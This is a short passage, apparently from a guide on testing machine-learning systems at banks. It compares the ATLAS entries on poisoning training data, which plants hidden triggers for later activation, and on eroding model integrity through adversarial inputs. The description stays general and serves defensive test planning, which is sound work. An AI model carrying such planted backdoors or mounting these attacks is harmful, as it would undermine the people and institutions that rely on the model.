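ATLAS describes attacks and imposes no duties, but a bank could use it to plan its tests. Its *Poison Training Data* entry covers changes to both data and labels, though it concentrates on hidden weaknesses that an attacker activates later, which are closer to an integrity attack. The *Erode AI Model Integrity* entry is closer in aim to an availability attack. It describes attackers who use adversarial inputs to degrade a model until its owner loses confidence in it and spends time and money repairing it and doing its work by hand. A bank that planned its tests from the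 poisoning entry alone might look for hidden triggers and never measure false alarms among ordinary customers.
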